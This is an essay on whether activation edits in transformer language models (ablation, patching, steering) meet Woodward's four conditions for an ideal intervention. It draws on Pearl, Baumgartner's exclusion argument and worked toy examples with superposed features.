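# Woodward's conditions for an ideal intervention, applied to edits of neural network activations

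## Woodward's definition and the three kinds of edit

In the philosophy of causation, an intervention is a change to one variable that can show whether that variable causes another. James Woodward gave the most fully developed definition, in four clauses, in *Making Things Happen* (2003). His examples come from weather, medicine and economics, but the clauses don't refer to human experimenters or any particular subject matter. They apply equally to a computer program whose internal state a researcher can overwrite, such as a large language model. To learn how a model produces its output, researchers change numbers inside it while it runs and use the effect on the output to judge whether the part they changed causes the behaviour. If the change does not count as an intervention, something else may have caused a shift in the output, and the conclusion does not follow.

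### Why changing X is not enough

A rough version of the idea is that X causes Y if changing X changes Y. Taken literally, this wrongly implies that barometer readings cause storms. Falling air pressure both lowers the reading and brings on storms, so if we lowered the reading by lowering the air pressure, a storm would follow. Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, calls this a badly designed experiment for finding out whether barometers cause storms.

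Moving the dial by hand can fail too. If the experimenter watches the air pressure and turns the dial to match, the dial still predicts the weather. Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, uses this case against the view that any free human action is good enough. A randomizing device with no causal link to the pressure does work. If the device sets the dial, readings and storms are no longer correlated, and the experimenter can correctly conclude that the readings do not cause the storms.

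The same entry has a second example, with a different fault. An experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect on their illness, but the experience of receiving treatment helps them recover. Suppose a coin toss decided who got the drug, and 60 of 100 treated patients recovered, compared with 40 of 100 untreated ones. The assignment was sound, and the treated patients did take the drug. But giving the drug affected recovery by a second route, through the patients' expectations, which accounts for all 20 extra recoveries.

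### The four clauses

Woodward's definition has three variables. X is the target variable, the one the experimenter means to change. Y is the outcome. I, the intervention variable, is whatever sets X: a hand on a dial, a coin toss that assigns patients, a line of code. The definition stands on page 98 of the 2003 book, and McCain (2015), in *Interventionism Defended*, quotes it in full. I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y when it meets these conditions:

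- I1: I causes X.
- I2: I works as a switch for all the other causes of X. At certain values of I, X stops depending on those other causes and depends on I alone.
- I3: Every directed path from I to Y goes through X. I does not cause Y directly, and it does not cause any of Y's other causes, with two exceptions: variables that lie between X and Y, and variables that lie between I and X and affect Y only by way of X.
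- I4: I is statistically independent of every variable that causes Y along a path that bypasses X.

An intervention is then I actually taking one of the values that fix X.

I1 guards against a false negative. If the barometer's dial has jammed, pushing it won't change the weather, but the experimenter learns nothing from this about what moving the dial would do.

The switch in I2 has an "off" position, in which X still responds to its usual causes, and one or more "on" positions, in which only I determines X. If someone pushes on a spring-mounted dial that measures air pressure, its reading is the pressure plus whatever the hand adds. The reading is still correlated with storms, so someone comparing the two may attribute the pressure's effect to the dial. Clamping the dial prevents this mistake because the reading no longer follows the pressure. Gebharter and Schurz, in *How Occam's Razor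 Provides a Neat Definition of Direct Causation*, state the condition as requiring that each "on" value of I gives some value of X probability 1. They point out that this is hard to achieve in some systems. For example, nobody can set the moment at which a uranium atom decays, but can at best change the probability.

I3 rules out the placebo effect, but it has exceptions because an intervention has to be able to work. If a drug cures people by changing something in the blood, that change is a cause of recovery (Y) distinct from swallowing the pill (X). I3 allows it because it comes after X on the way to Y. Opening the bottle comes before X and is also allowed, provided it affects the patient only by making the pill available. Gebharter and Schurz note that Woodward, unlike writers who demand "surgical" interventions, lets I directly cause several variables at once, so long as the extra ones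 do not affect Y by a path around X. For example, giving out pills also produces empty packets, which doesn't violate I3 because the packets don't affect recovery.

The experimenter who copies the air pressure onto the dial violates I4 but not I3, because the pressure affects both the experimenter's hand and the storm, while no path runs from the hand to the storm. Woodward's earlier definition, in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997), already excluded such common causes under the clause about other routes, but it also listed independence separately. Woodward included the separate clause because the intervention variable I might be correlated with another cause of Y without any causal explanation for the correlation. He rejects the principle, named after Hans Reichenbach, that every correlation has a causal explanation, and says that the separate clause would be unnecessary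 if the principle were true.

Gebharter and Schurz point out that the definition's wording does not explicitly rule out Y causing I. If storms made people turn the dial, dial positions would correlate with storms, and under the definition this correlation could wrongly count as evidence that the dial causes storms. Gebharter and Schurz rule this out in their reconstruction by requiring that nothing in the model causes I.

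Only I3 and I4 mention Y, but they make the whole definition relative to a particular Y. The same act can be an intervention on X with respect to one outcome but not another. Giving someone a pill is not an intervention on swallowing the drug with respect to recovery, because it also creates expectations that affect recovery. It may well be one with respect to the drug's concentration in the blood, since expecting to get better does not put the drug there. A procedure therefore has to be checked separately for each outcome.

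Woodward's definition of causation can look circular because it relies on interventions, which are themselves defined in causal terms. He accepts that it does not reduce causation to anything non-causal, but in the 1997 paper he argues that this does not make it useless in practice. To check the clauses, an experimenter must know how I works and what else affects Y, but need not already know whether X affects Y, because the requirement is that any change I makes to Y must come through X.

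### The later wording

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry restates the conditions as M1 to M4, but in a different order, and the content does not match clause for clause.

| 2003 clause | Encyclopedia clause | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| I1 and I2 | M1: I is the only cause of X, and X's previous causes no longer affect it | M1 describes only the "on" state; I2 also has an "off" state |
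| I3, on direct routes | M2: I does not directly cause Y by a route around X | No real difference |
| I3, on Y's other causes | M4: I leaves Y's causes at their old values, except those on the path from I through X to Y | M4 is about values, I3 about causal paths |
| I4 | M3: nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route around X | I4 also excludes correlations that have no common cause |

Only the last difference is likely to change a verdict. Imagine an experimenter who turns the dial down one notch a day, during a month in which the air pressure happens to fall every day. The pressure does not cause the turning, so M3 has no objection. But the two are correlated, and the dial will again seem to bring on storms. I4 rules this out. From here on, I1 to I4 always mean the clauses of the 2003 definition. (In Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, he extends the framework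 to properties that depend on underlying realizers, which matters for features made of activations.)

### Direct and contributing causes

Woodward distinguishes several kinds of cause, and the clauses depend on which one is meant. He illustrates the difference with birth control pills. The pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly. They also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk, so they lower it indirectly. Suppose, with numbers made up for the purpose, that B is the dose, P the rate of pregnancy and T the rate of thrombosis, and that

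$$P = 10 - 2B, \qquad T = 6B + 3P.$$

At B = 0, P is 10 and T is 30. At B = 1, P falls to 8, and T is 6 + 24, which is still 30. The effects along the two routes cancel, so changing B alone never changes T. The total effect of B on T, meaning the change in T when everything downstream of B can respond, is therefore zero. If a separate intervention holds P at 10, raising B from 0 to 1 raises T from 30 to 36. This increase of 6 is the direct effect, meaning the change in T with the other variables held fixed.

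X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if a possible intervention on X would change Y (or the probabilities of its values) while interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. Whether X is a direct cause can therefore depend on which variables are in the set. For example, a pill that is a direct cause of a clot may stop being one if the set gains a variable for some step in the blood between them, because holding that step fixed would block the effect. Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, reads the 2003 text as requiring that it be possible both to intervene on X and to hold the other variables fixed. On this reading, X is not a direct cause if either is impossible. Baumgartner argues that by 2008 Woodward had moved to a different position, on which the claim that X causes Y has no clear meaning in such cases and is neither true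 nor false.

X is a contributing cause of Y if there is a path from X to Y in which each variable is a direct cause of the next, and some intervention on X changes Y while the variables off that path stay fixed at some value.

McCain reports that "cause", where it appears without qualification in Woodward's four clauses, means contributing cause. This makes I3 stricter than it looks. Suppose an experimenter's act disturbs two other causes of Y, and the disturbances cancel so that together they have no effect on Y. I3 still fails, because the act has changed contributing causes of Y by routes that avoid X, and the cancellation might not hold in slightly different circumstances.

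The size of an effect also depends on the background circumstances. The encyclopedia entry defines the effect of changing X from one value to another as the difference between the two resulting values of Y in a stated background. For a language model, the background includes the text it is processing.

Judea Pearl does not use an intervention variable I. He describes a system by one equation for each variable, and the operator do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation alone. Observing a low barometer reading raises the probability of a storm, but do(reading = low) does not, because it deletes the equation that was the only link between the reading and pressure. The operator assumes a perfectly clean change and does not specify what sort of process would produce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the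 Interventionist Account* reports Alexander Reutlinger's objection that simply setting X in some such way can explain the meaning of causal claims as well as Woodward's conditions do. He may be right about meaning, but someone judging an actual procedure still has to find out whether the pill, the hand or the code did what the do-operator assumes, and Woodward's conditions list what to check.

### What there is to edit in a transformer

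Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers and a vector of 768 numbers, according to *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026).

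Each layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, describe the procedure: a head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" vector for every token, compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to get a set of weights, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately and passes the vector through a bank of simple units, the neurons; GPT-2's smallest version has 3,072 of them in each layer. Before either part reads the stream, a normalization step rescales the vector it receives to a standard size. If r is the stream at one position, each part therefore makes an update of the form

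$$r := r + f(\mathrm{norm}(r)).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Y is often the difference between two logits, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Berlin".

An activation is any number or vector that the network computes between its input and its output. The network is easy to treat as a causal system of the kind Pearl and Woodward discuss. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) does this explicitly, with the input coming from outside, the activations and the output as the variables, and the functions that compute them as the equations. There is no hidden randomness, so the same input with the same edit always gives the same result. Researchers have some freedom in choosing the variables. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, allows the nodes of a causal graph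 to be either components, such as attention and MLP layers, or features. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as whether a noun is plural. It often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons.

### Three edits

Millière and Buckner connect activation editing to Woodward by comparing the removal of information about one property from a network's activations to a hypothetical intervention that cuts the property's links to the system while the other mechanisms go on as before. The comparison holds to the extent that an actual edit satisfies the four clauses. In each of the three common edits, I is the edit itself, its "off" state is the ordinary run of the model, and h is the activation under study.

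Ablation replaces h with a value c that does not depend on what the network would have computed for the current input:

$$h := c.$$

The constant may be zero, the average of h over many inputs, or the value of h on some unrelated input. Early work on neural networks disabled units at random and found that performance declines gradually as more units are disabled. Later researchers disabled particular units to test a guess about what they do. To test whether a few upstream components determine a given neuron's activation, *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* instead keeps the actual contributions of those components and replaces the direct contributions of all the others with their averages. If the neuron's input barely changes, those few components are enough to determine its activation.

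A patch takes the new value from another run of the same model:

$$h_{\text{base}} := h_{\text{source}}.$$

The names "source" and "base" for the two runs follow *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). In Millière and Buckner's example, the source input is "The capital of France is" and the base input is "The capital of Germany is". The researcher first runs the model on the France sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the Germany sentence, which gives the ordinary answer, "Berlin". The researcher then repeats the Germany run, replacing one component's activation with the stored one and letting the rest of the network compute as usual. If the score for "Paris" rises sharply, the component evidently carries information that the model uses to produce its answer. Repeating this for one component after another maps where the relevant information is. Researchers also call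 the method causal tracing or interchange intervention.

The two inputs can be the same. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt correctly once and incorrectly the next time. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) copied the residual stream, at one layer and one step of the answer, from a correct run into an incorrect run of the same prompt to test whether the answer would become correct. It also copied in the opposite direction to test whether a correct answer would become incorrect.

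Steering adds a multiple of a chosen vector v to the activation:

$$h := h + \alpha v.$$

The vector is meant to point in the direction of some feature, and α sets the strength of the edit, which is off at α = 0. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have used such directions to influence sentiment, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses a request. The results depend heavily on the layer, the strength, the prompts and the model. A vector chosen for one behaviour may also make the text less coherent or unintentionally activate a correlated feature.

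Steering is a soft intervention, which shifts the target but leaves its usual causes at work. Ablation and patching are hard interventions, which override those causes. Suppose that h is a single number, equal to 2 on one prompt and 4 on another. Ablation to zero makes it 0 on both, and a patch from a source run where h was 5 makes it 5 on both. Steering with αv = 3 gives 5 on the first prompt and 7 on the second, so h still depends on the prompt.

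## Why overwriting an activation meets all four clauses

Biologists and economists can rarely change one variable without disturbing others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts weather, brains and economies with neural networks, where researchers can measure and change every internal number with perfect precision. That precision is enough to satisfy all four of Woodward's clauses when the target variable is a whole activation vector and the input stays the same, but not when the target is a feature that the vector encodes.

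### The network as a causal model

Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a function for each variable that computes its value from the others. One variable is a parent of another if changing the first can change the second while everything else is held at some fixed setting. If there are no loops, each input determines exactly one value for every variable. A single pass through a transformer computes these values layer by layer.

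A toy network, with invented numbers, is enough to check the clauses. Let s be what the input puts into the residual stream, h the output of an attention head, m the output of an MLP, and Y the outcome. To keep the arithmetic short, each is a single number and there is no normalization:

$$h = 2s, \qquad m = s + h, \qquad Y = s + h + m.$$

The head reads s. The MLP reads the stream after the head has added to it, and Y is the final stream, s + h + m. For s = 1 we get h = 2, m = 3 and Y = 6.

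Overwriting h amounts to Pearl's do(h = c), with a constant in place of the function for h. Woodward's definition also needs an intervention variable, so we add one to the equation:

$$h = \begin{cases} 2s & \text{if } I = \text{off} \\ c & \text{if } I = c. \end{cases}$$

Here I stands for the researcher's line of code. The software usually computes h as normal, and then a short function the researcher has attached at that point replaces the result with c. When I = 5, h = 5, m = 6 and Y = 12.

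### Checking the clauses

Take h as the target variable X, and keep the input at s = 1.

I1 holds because switching the edit I from "off" to 5 changes h from 2 to 5. Setting I to 2 would have left h unchanged, but I1 only requires that some values of I change h.

I2 holds because h is now 5 whatever the input is. With s = 2 the head would compute 4, and the code would overwrite that with 5 too. The input, all earlier layers and the head's own weights therefore no longer affect h.

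The edit meets I3 even though it changed m as well as h, and m is a cause of Y. m changed only because the MLP reads h, and it lies between X and Y, where I3 allows changes. The only cause of Y that is not downstream of h is s, which is still 1. I appears only in the equation for h, so it has no other route to Y. A programming error could create one. For example, if the software stores h in the same block of memory as another activation, overwriting h also overwrites that activation. Researchers can catch this by comparing the edited run with the ordinary one and checking that only h and the activations downstream of it have changed.

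For I4, suppose the researcher overwrites h with 0, 2 and 5 on the same prompt and gets Y = 2, 6 and 12. Since s is 1 in all three runs, it can't be correlated with the value written in. The differences in Y therefore all come from h, at 2 per unit. Across many prompts, the prompt and the value could vary together, because the same person usually picks both.

The same argument holds when h is a vector, provided that X is the whole vector. If h has 768 entries, the code writes in 768 values. If X were only the first entry, the other 767 would be among Y's other causes, and an edit that also changed them would violate I3.

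It is also easy to hold other variables fixed in the network. *Intervening on time derivatives* (Friend 2021) distinguishes testing interventions, which change the suspected cause, from control interventions, which hold other variables fixed. In the toy network, one line of code sets h to 5 and another keeps m at 3. Y is then 1 + 5 + 3 = 9, so the direct effect of the change in h is 3, and the total effect is 6.

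Physical systems don't always allow this. In Friend's example, a speed gun responds to a car's velocity and not to its position, but nobody can change the velocity over a stretch of road without also changing the car's position, because position is by definition the integral of velocity. But h and m are connected only by the functions that the network runs, and code can override those functions to give h and m any pair of values.

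### From the vector to the feature

Researchers usually want to conclude that the model's representation of a concept, such as nationality, affects the output, not only that a certain vector does. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, steering can help show whether a feature is causal, because changing a causal feature should change the model's behaviour predictably.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox of the field that researchers can intervene anywhere in a network as precisely as they like and still not understand it. The variables that would explain the network's behaviour are generally not neurons or weights. They compare these variables to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They also say that an activation represents a property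 only if the model uses the information, so that removing what the activation carries about that property would make the model do worse at its task. This condition concerns information about one property, whereas overwriting the vector also removes everything else it carries.

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) raises a similar difficulty for ablation. Networks spread information over many units, so damaging one part disturbs activity across the network, which makes it hard to work out what that part was doing.

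An example with two features makes the problem exact, and the later discussion of each clause returns to it. Let the activation r be a vector of two numbers that encodes two features, u and t. The network writes each feature along its own direction:

$$e_u = (1,\ 0), \qquad e_t = (0.6,\ 0.8), \qquad r = u\,e_u + t\,e_t = (u + 0.6t,\ 0.8t).$$

The directions overlap, so the first number in r is a mixture of u and t. To recover a feature, we take the dot product of r with a reading direction, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The reading directions are

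$$f_u = (1,\ -0.75), \qquad f_t = (0,\ 1.25).$$

They give back exactly the two features:

$$f_u \cdot r = u + 0.6t - 0.75 \times 0.8t = u, \qquad f_t \cdot r = 1.25 \times 0.8t = t.$$

Because of the overlap, f_u is not the same as e_u. Reading with e_u would give u + 0.6t. The outcome is

$$Y = 2u + 3t.$$

Suppose that u = 1 and t = 2 on some prompt, so r = (2.2, 1.6) and Y = 8. Adding e_u to r is a clean change because it raises u by 1 and leaves t alone. The new vector is (3.2, 1.6), where f_u gives 3.2 − 1.2 = 2 and f_t still gives 2. Y rises to 10, and the increase of 2 matches the coefficient of u. By contrast, projecting out e_u leaves a value of u that depends on t, and steering along f_u changes t as well as u.

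| Edit | r | u | t | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.2, 1.6) | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Clean increase of u by 1 | (3.2, 1.6) | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Second number set to 0 | (2.2, 0) | 2.2 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Whole vector patched from another run | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The patch in the last row comes from a source run where u was 2 and t was 0, so it raises u by 1 and lowers t from 2 to 0. The change in u raises Y by 2 and the change in t lowers Y by 6, so Y falls by 4. A researcher who thinks of the patch as an edit to u will wrongly conclude that u lowers Y.

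As an edit to r, the patch satisfies all four clauses, and replacing (2.2, 1.6) with (2, 0) does lower Y by 4. The mistake is to reinterpret the patch afterwards as an intervention on u. If X is u, then t is another cause of Y, and the patch changes t by a route that does not go through u, so I3 fails. Leaving t out of the causal diagram does not help because, as Friend points out, Woodward's clauses are not relative to a chosen set of variables, unlike his definition of direct cause. If the edit reaches Y by a route that bypasses X in even one correct model, it is not an intervention on X with respect to Y.

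Editing single numbers is no safer. In the third row, setting the second number to 0 removes t but also raises u from 1 to 2.2, because f_u uses that number to correct for t's contribution to the first number. Geiger and colleagues identify this as a general limit of ordinary hard and soft interventions. These replace a variable's whole mechanism, so they cannot isolate a quantity spread over several activations that also encode other quantities.

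Geiger and colleagues' remedy is a more general operation, the interventional, which turns the old mechanism into a new one. In the example, an interventional could read u and t from r, replace u with 2, and rebuild r from the new pair. On the prompt above, this writes (3.2, 1.6). On another prompt, with u = 1 and t = 0, it writes (2, 0). Both vectors have u = 2, but no single constant would work for both prompts, because the result depends on the t that the network computed. Geiger and colleagues show that suitable families of such operations behave just like hard interventions on a translated set of variables, which here are u and t instead of the two raw numbers. But a researcher has to know the translation to build an interventional, and in a real network nobody supplies e_u and f_u in advance.

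### Is "setting" the variable enough?

If overwriting an activation vector always meets the four clauses, they may seem unnecessary, since Pearl's do-operator would lead to the same verdict with a simpler definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls Pearl's notion a setting intervention and contrasts it with a possibility-constrained notion, on which X causes Y only if an intervention on X is possible in some non-trivial sense.

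Reutlinger (2012), in *Getting Rid of Interventions*, argues that setting X to a new value is enough. Woodward requires only that an intervention be logically possible, and Reutlinger replies that such interventions add nothing to the meaning of a causal claim. We can instead imagine that a small miracle gives X its new value, and then work out whether Y would differ. Woodward's theory then becomes another counterfactual theory of causation. Reutlinger adds that if merely possible interventions were indispensable, the theory would evaluate counterfactuals wrongly.

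Woodward answers, in the encyclopedia's supplement on recent criticisms, that the two notions do not always agree. He considers a variable that takes the value "kitten" or "lizard". We can write an equation that links it to being warm-blooded and set it to either value, so on the setting view being a kitten causes warm blood. But we have no coherent idea of what it would be to turn a lizard into a kitten, so on the possibility-constrained view the claim is defective. He also considers two entangled particles. A law links their spins, so setting one in the equation changes the other, yet most physicists deny that either causes the other. Woodward grants that anyone who accepts these causal claims will count such cases in favour of setting.

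In the entry's notes, Woodward describes another difficulty, about direction, which he credits to Christopher Hitchcock. An equation that links the moon's pull to the tides can be solved for either one. If intervening only means plugging in values and calculating the rest, then setting the tides to a new level "changes" the moon's pull.

None of these disagreements arises for raw activations. In the toy equation h = 2s, setting h to 5 leaves s at 1, because the program computes h from s and not the reverse. Rearranging the equation to s = h/2 would give s = 2.5, but the program never does that calculation. It is also plainly possible to give h another value, since one line of code does it. So for whole vectors on a fixed input, Reutlinger is right that the clauses never change the verdict.

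I1 to I4 are useful for features on either view, because the code changes u only indirectly, by writing to r. Someone who takes the setting view can say that "raising u by 1 raises Y by 2" is true whatever any experimenter does. On this view, the meaning of the claim doesn't depend on I1 to I4, but we can still use them to check whether a given patch had the effect of do(u = 2).

On Woodward's view they belong to the meaning too, although his requirement is weak. It may be physically impossible to move the moon without also affecting the tides in some other way, such as through the gravity of whatever moved it. He still accepts that the moon's pull causes the tides, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what a clean change would do. Likewise, a claim about a feature can be true even if every edit researchers have tried is a bad experiment, as long as a clean edit is coherent and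 there are good grounds for saying what would follow from it. In the two-feature example, adding e_u is a clean edit.

The two views come apart over features that cannot vary separately. Suppose that a researcher gives the sum w = u + t a name of its own and treats it as a third feature. The outcome can then be written as

$$Y = k\,w + (2 - k)\,u + (3 - k)\,t$$

for any number k, since the terms in k cancel. If we set w one unit higher on paper and keep u and t where they are, Y changes by k, which can be anything. No edit to r could do this, because w is just the sum of the other two. On Woodward's view there is therefore no true claim about the direct effect of w alongside u and t.

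The network computes Y = 2r₁ + 2.25r₂ from the activation, where r₁ and r₂ are the two raw numbers. This equation contains none of u, t and w, so a defender of setting could not justify keeping u and t while excluding w as a separate cause by arguing that only the equation the network really computes should count. The defender would need a further rule about which features can appear together in a causal model, such as Woodward's requirement that each can be changed while the others stay fixed.

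## Can a feature be changed apart from its activations?

A feature's value depends on some pattern of activations, so no edit can change the feature without changing some activations. The activations also cause the output, so every edit to a feature seems to change another cause of the output, which I3 forbids. If so, there are no interventions on features. Even the clean edit in the two-feature example would fail, and on Woodward's definition of causation no feature would cause anything that a model does. Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty when they asked whether decisions cause actions.

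### Baumgartner's argument

Suppose a process in someone's brain is enough to make their arm move. If their decision to move it is something other than that process, the decision doesn't seem to cause the movement. This is the causal exclusion argument, best known from the work of Jaegwon Kim. Some philosophers hoped that Woodward's theory would let them answer it by experiment. They would change the decision, hold fixed anything that causes both the decision and the movement, and see whether the movement changes.

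Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, argues that Woodward's 2003 definition leads to the opposite result. Call the decision M, the brain process that realizes it P, and the movement Y. The argument has five premises:

1. P causes Y. Baumgartner bases this on the assumption that every physical event with a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
2. M supervenes on P, which means that M cannot change unless P changes.
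3. M and P are different properties, and neither causes the other.
4. An intervention on M with respect to Y has to satisfy I1 to I4.
5. M causes Y only if such an intervention is possible.

By premises 1 and 3, P affects Y along a path that does not contain M. I4 therefore requires the intervention variable I to be independent of P. But I1 requires I to change M, and by premise 2 every change in M comes with a change in P, so I and P cannot be independent. I3 also fails, because I affects Y through P without passing through M. No intervention on M is therefore possible, so by premise 5 M does not cause Y.

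Leaving P out of the causal diagram doesn't help, because the four clauses don't depend on which variables the diagram includes. Baumgartner considers making them depend on this, but rejects the change because it would allow ordinary confounding. The experimenter who sets the barometer's dial to match the air pressure would then satisfy the clauses if the diagram showed only the hand, the dial and the storm.

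Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, give a version that does not assume premise 1. They suppose that M causes Y, so that some intervention on M changes Y. That intervention must also change P, because a single state of P cannot realize two values of M. Making the same change to P directly would then also change Y, so P is a cause of Y. The intervention on M therefore affects Y through P as well as through M, which means it does not qualify as an intervention, contradicting the supposition.

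### From decisions to features

To apply the argument to a language model, let M be a feature u, P the activation vector r that encodes it, and Y the difference between two logits. Most of the premises are more certain here than for brains. The program computes Y from r, so r causes Y. The value of u is a function of r, so u can't change unless r does. And u does not cause r or result from it, because u is a quantity we can calculate from r at the same point in the computation.

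Gebharter and Sekatskaya try to avoid the argument by weakening supervenience, so that one physical state is compatible with more than one mental state. In their example, a brain state occurs with one mental state with probability 0.75 and with another with probability 0.25. An intervention could then change the mental state without changing the brain state. This doesn't work for features, because a reading direction gives exactly one value of u for each r.

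The argument transfers least well to linear features at premise 3, which treats M and P as different properties. Baumgartner is addressing philosophers who hold that mental states are not reducible to brain states, some of whom add that mental states have causal powers of their own. A linear feature lacks this independence because it is a weighted sum of activations, and we can write down the weights.

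A human concept may not be definable in this way. Researchers might find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but whether "the bridge is open" is true depends on the bridge. An edit along the direction changes what the network encodes about the statement, not whether the statement is true. The statement's truth doesn't supervene on the activations, so the exclusion argument doesn't apply to it. When an edit targets a feature, X has to be the value that the network encodes. The closest parallels to the mind are intermediate cases, in which the activations determine whether the network represents a concept but nobody has a formula for it.

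### Woodward's exemption for realizers

In his 2011 paper, Woodward replies that exclusion arguments rest on a mistake about what to hold fixed when testing a causal claim. He revises the definition of an intervention variable to fit. Baumgartner calls the revised definition IV*. It keeps I1 and I2 and weakens the other two clauses:

- I3*: Every directed path from I to Y goes through X, or through a variable that is related to X by supervenience or by definition.
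- I4*: I is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except causes on a path through X or through such a related variable.

Woodward changes his account of direct causes in the same way. To test whether X directly causes Y, we still hold other variables fixed, except the realizers of X and Y. According to Baumgartner, Woodward says he always meant the 2003 definition this way.

One of his reasons comes from ordinary scientific practice. We can describe a drug by its large-scale properties, such as which pill it is and the dose, or we can describe it molecule by molecule. No trial can change the pill while keeping all the molecules the same, and the molecules affect recovery, but nobody concludes from this that the pill has no effect.

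Woodward (2022) defends the exemption further in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*. He rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave its realizer unchanged. The intervention changes both at once, and the realizer's new state must be consistent with the higher-level variable's new value. He also denies that a realizer is a confounder, an outside cause that could be responsible for the change in Y. Air pressure is a confounder in the barometer experiment because we can move the dial while holding the pressure steady, and storms then stop following the dial. We can't run this test on a feature, because we can't change it while holding fixed the vector that encodes it.

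Under IV*, an edit that raises u by changing r can be an intervention on u, because u supervenes on r and the exemption therefore covers r. The exemption does not cover another feature t that shares the vector, since u does not supervene on t and is not defined by it. If the edit also changes t, and t affects Y, the edit still violates I3*.

Baumgartner objects that Woodward's examples do not support the exemption in the case it was meant for. One example is total cholesterol, which is defined as the sum of two kinds of cholesterol. Baumgartner agrees that nobody should hold the two kinds fixed while testing the total. Because the total is just their sum, "the total causes heart disease" and "the two kinds cause heart disease" describe one mechanism in more or less detail. But on the view he is discussing, a decision is distinct from the brain process. When two distinct properties might both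 affect Y, we normally require that one be held fixed while the other is tested. Supervenience makes that impossible, but this doesn't show that the test is unnecessary.

Baumgartner also points out that IV* leads to a conclusion that no experiment supports. A diagram with an arrow from M to Y and a diagram in which only P has an arrow to Y predict the same result for every intervention that IV* allows. They differ only on what would happen if M changed while P stayed fixed, which is impossible. Yet applying IV* always leads to the diagram with the arrow from M. Woodward answers that there is no causal difference where no manipulation would turn out differently, so the diagrams represent the same structure. Baumgartner replies that drawing the arrow is then only a convention, and that we could just as well adopt the convention of drawing as few arrows as possible.

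The objection has some force for minds, but very little for linear features. A linear feature is a weighted sum of activations, much as total cholesterol is the sum of its two kinds, and Baumgartner himself accepts the exemption for cholesterol. It may well be a convention to say that u causes Y when we could say that r does, and steering a model doesn't require u to affect the output in addition to r. But it is not a matter of convention whether a change in u has the same effect whichever activations produce that change.

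### Independent fixability

The revised definition depends on distinguishing a variable's realizers from rival causes. Woodward's test for this is independent fixability, which a set of variables passes if interventions can set each variable to any value it could take on its own, whatever values other interventions give the rest. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, adopts a very similar condition, based on the idea that only variables with no necessary connection between them can be cause and effect.

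A feature and the vector that encodes it fail the test, because choosing the vector r leaves only one possible value for the feature u. A feature in layer 5 and a neuron in layer 9 pass, because code can set them independently.

In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward discusses Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's model of how the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the ion channels within it. Hodgkin and Huxley used a device called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at whatever level they chose, regardless of what the channels did, just as overwriting sets an activation to a chosen value. Other interventions can alter the channels while the clamp holds the voltage steady. The voltage and the state of the channels are therefore distinct enough for one to cause the other, even though the channels are parts of the membrane.

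Requiring independent fixability does not make higher-level variables count as causes unless we also adopt IV*. If we apply Woodward's definitions only to sets of variables that are independently fixable, they don't apply to the set of M, P and Y. As Baumgartner notes, this blocks the exclusion argument but doesn't establish that M causes Y. Dropping P leaves M and Y, which are independently fixable, but under the 2003 clauses P is still a cause of Y even when it is not in the set, so there is still no intervention on M.

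Nor does a set that passes always give a unique answer. Suppose that two neurons have activations a and b, that a feature p is their sum, and that

$$p = a + b, \qquad Y = 3a - b.$$

The set {p, a, b} fails because any two of its members determine the third, but {p, a} and {p, b} both pass. If we raise p by 1 and hold a fixed, b must rise by 1, and Y falls by 1. If we hold b fixed instead, a must rise by 1, and Y rises by 3. The effect of p on Y therefore depends on whether we hold a or b fixed.

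### Total cholesterol

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe the same problem in medicine. There are two kinds of cholesterol. LDL causes heart disease, HDL prevents it, and researchers who know of neither kind measure only the total. In the invented figures that Spirtes and Scheines use, each kind is either low or high:

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
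|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if the treatment produces high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 if it produces low HDL and high LDL. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous, because "set the total to medium" doesn't specify which combination the treatment produces.

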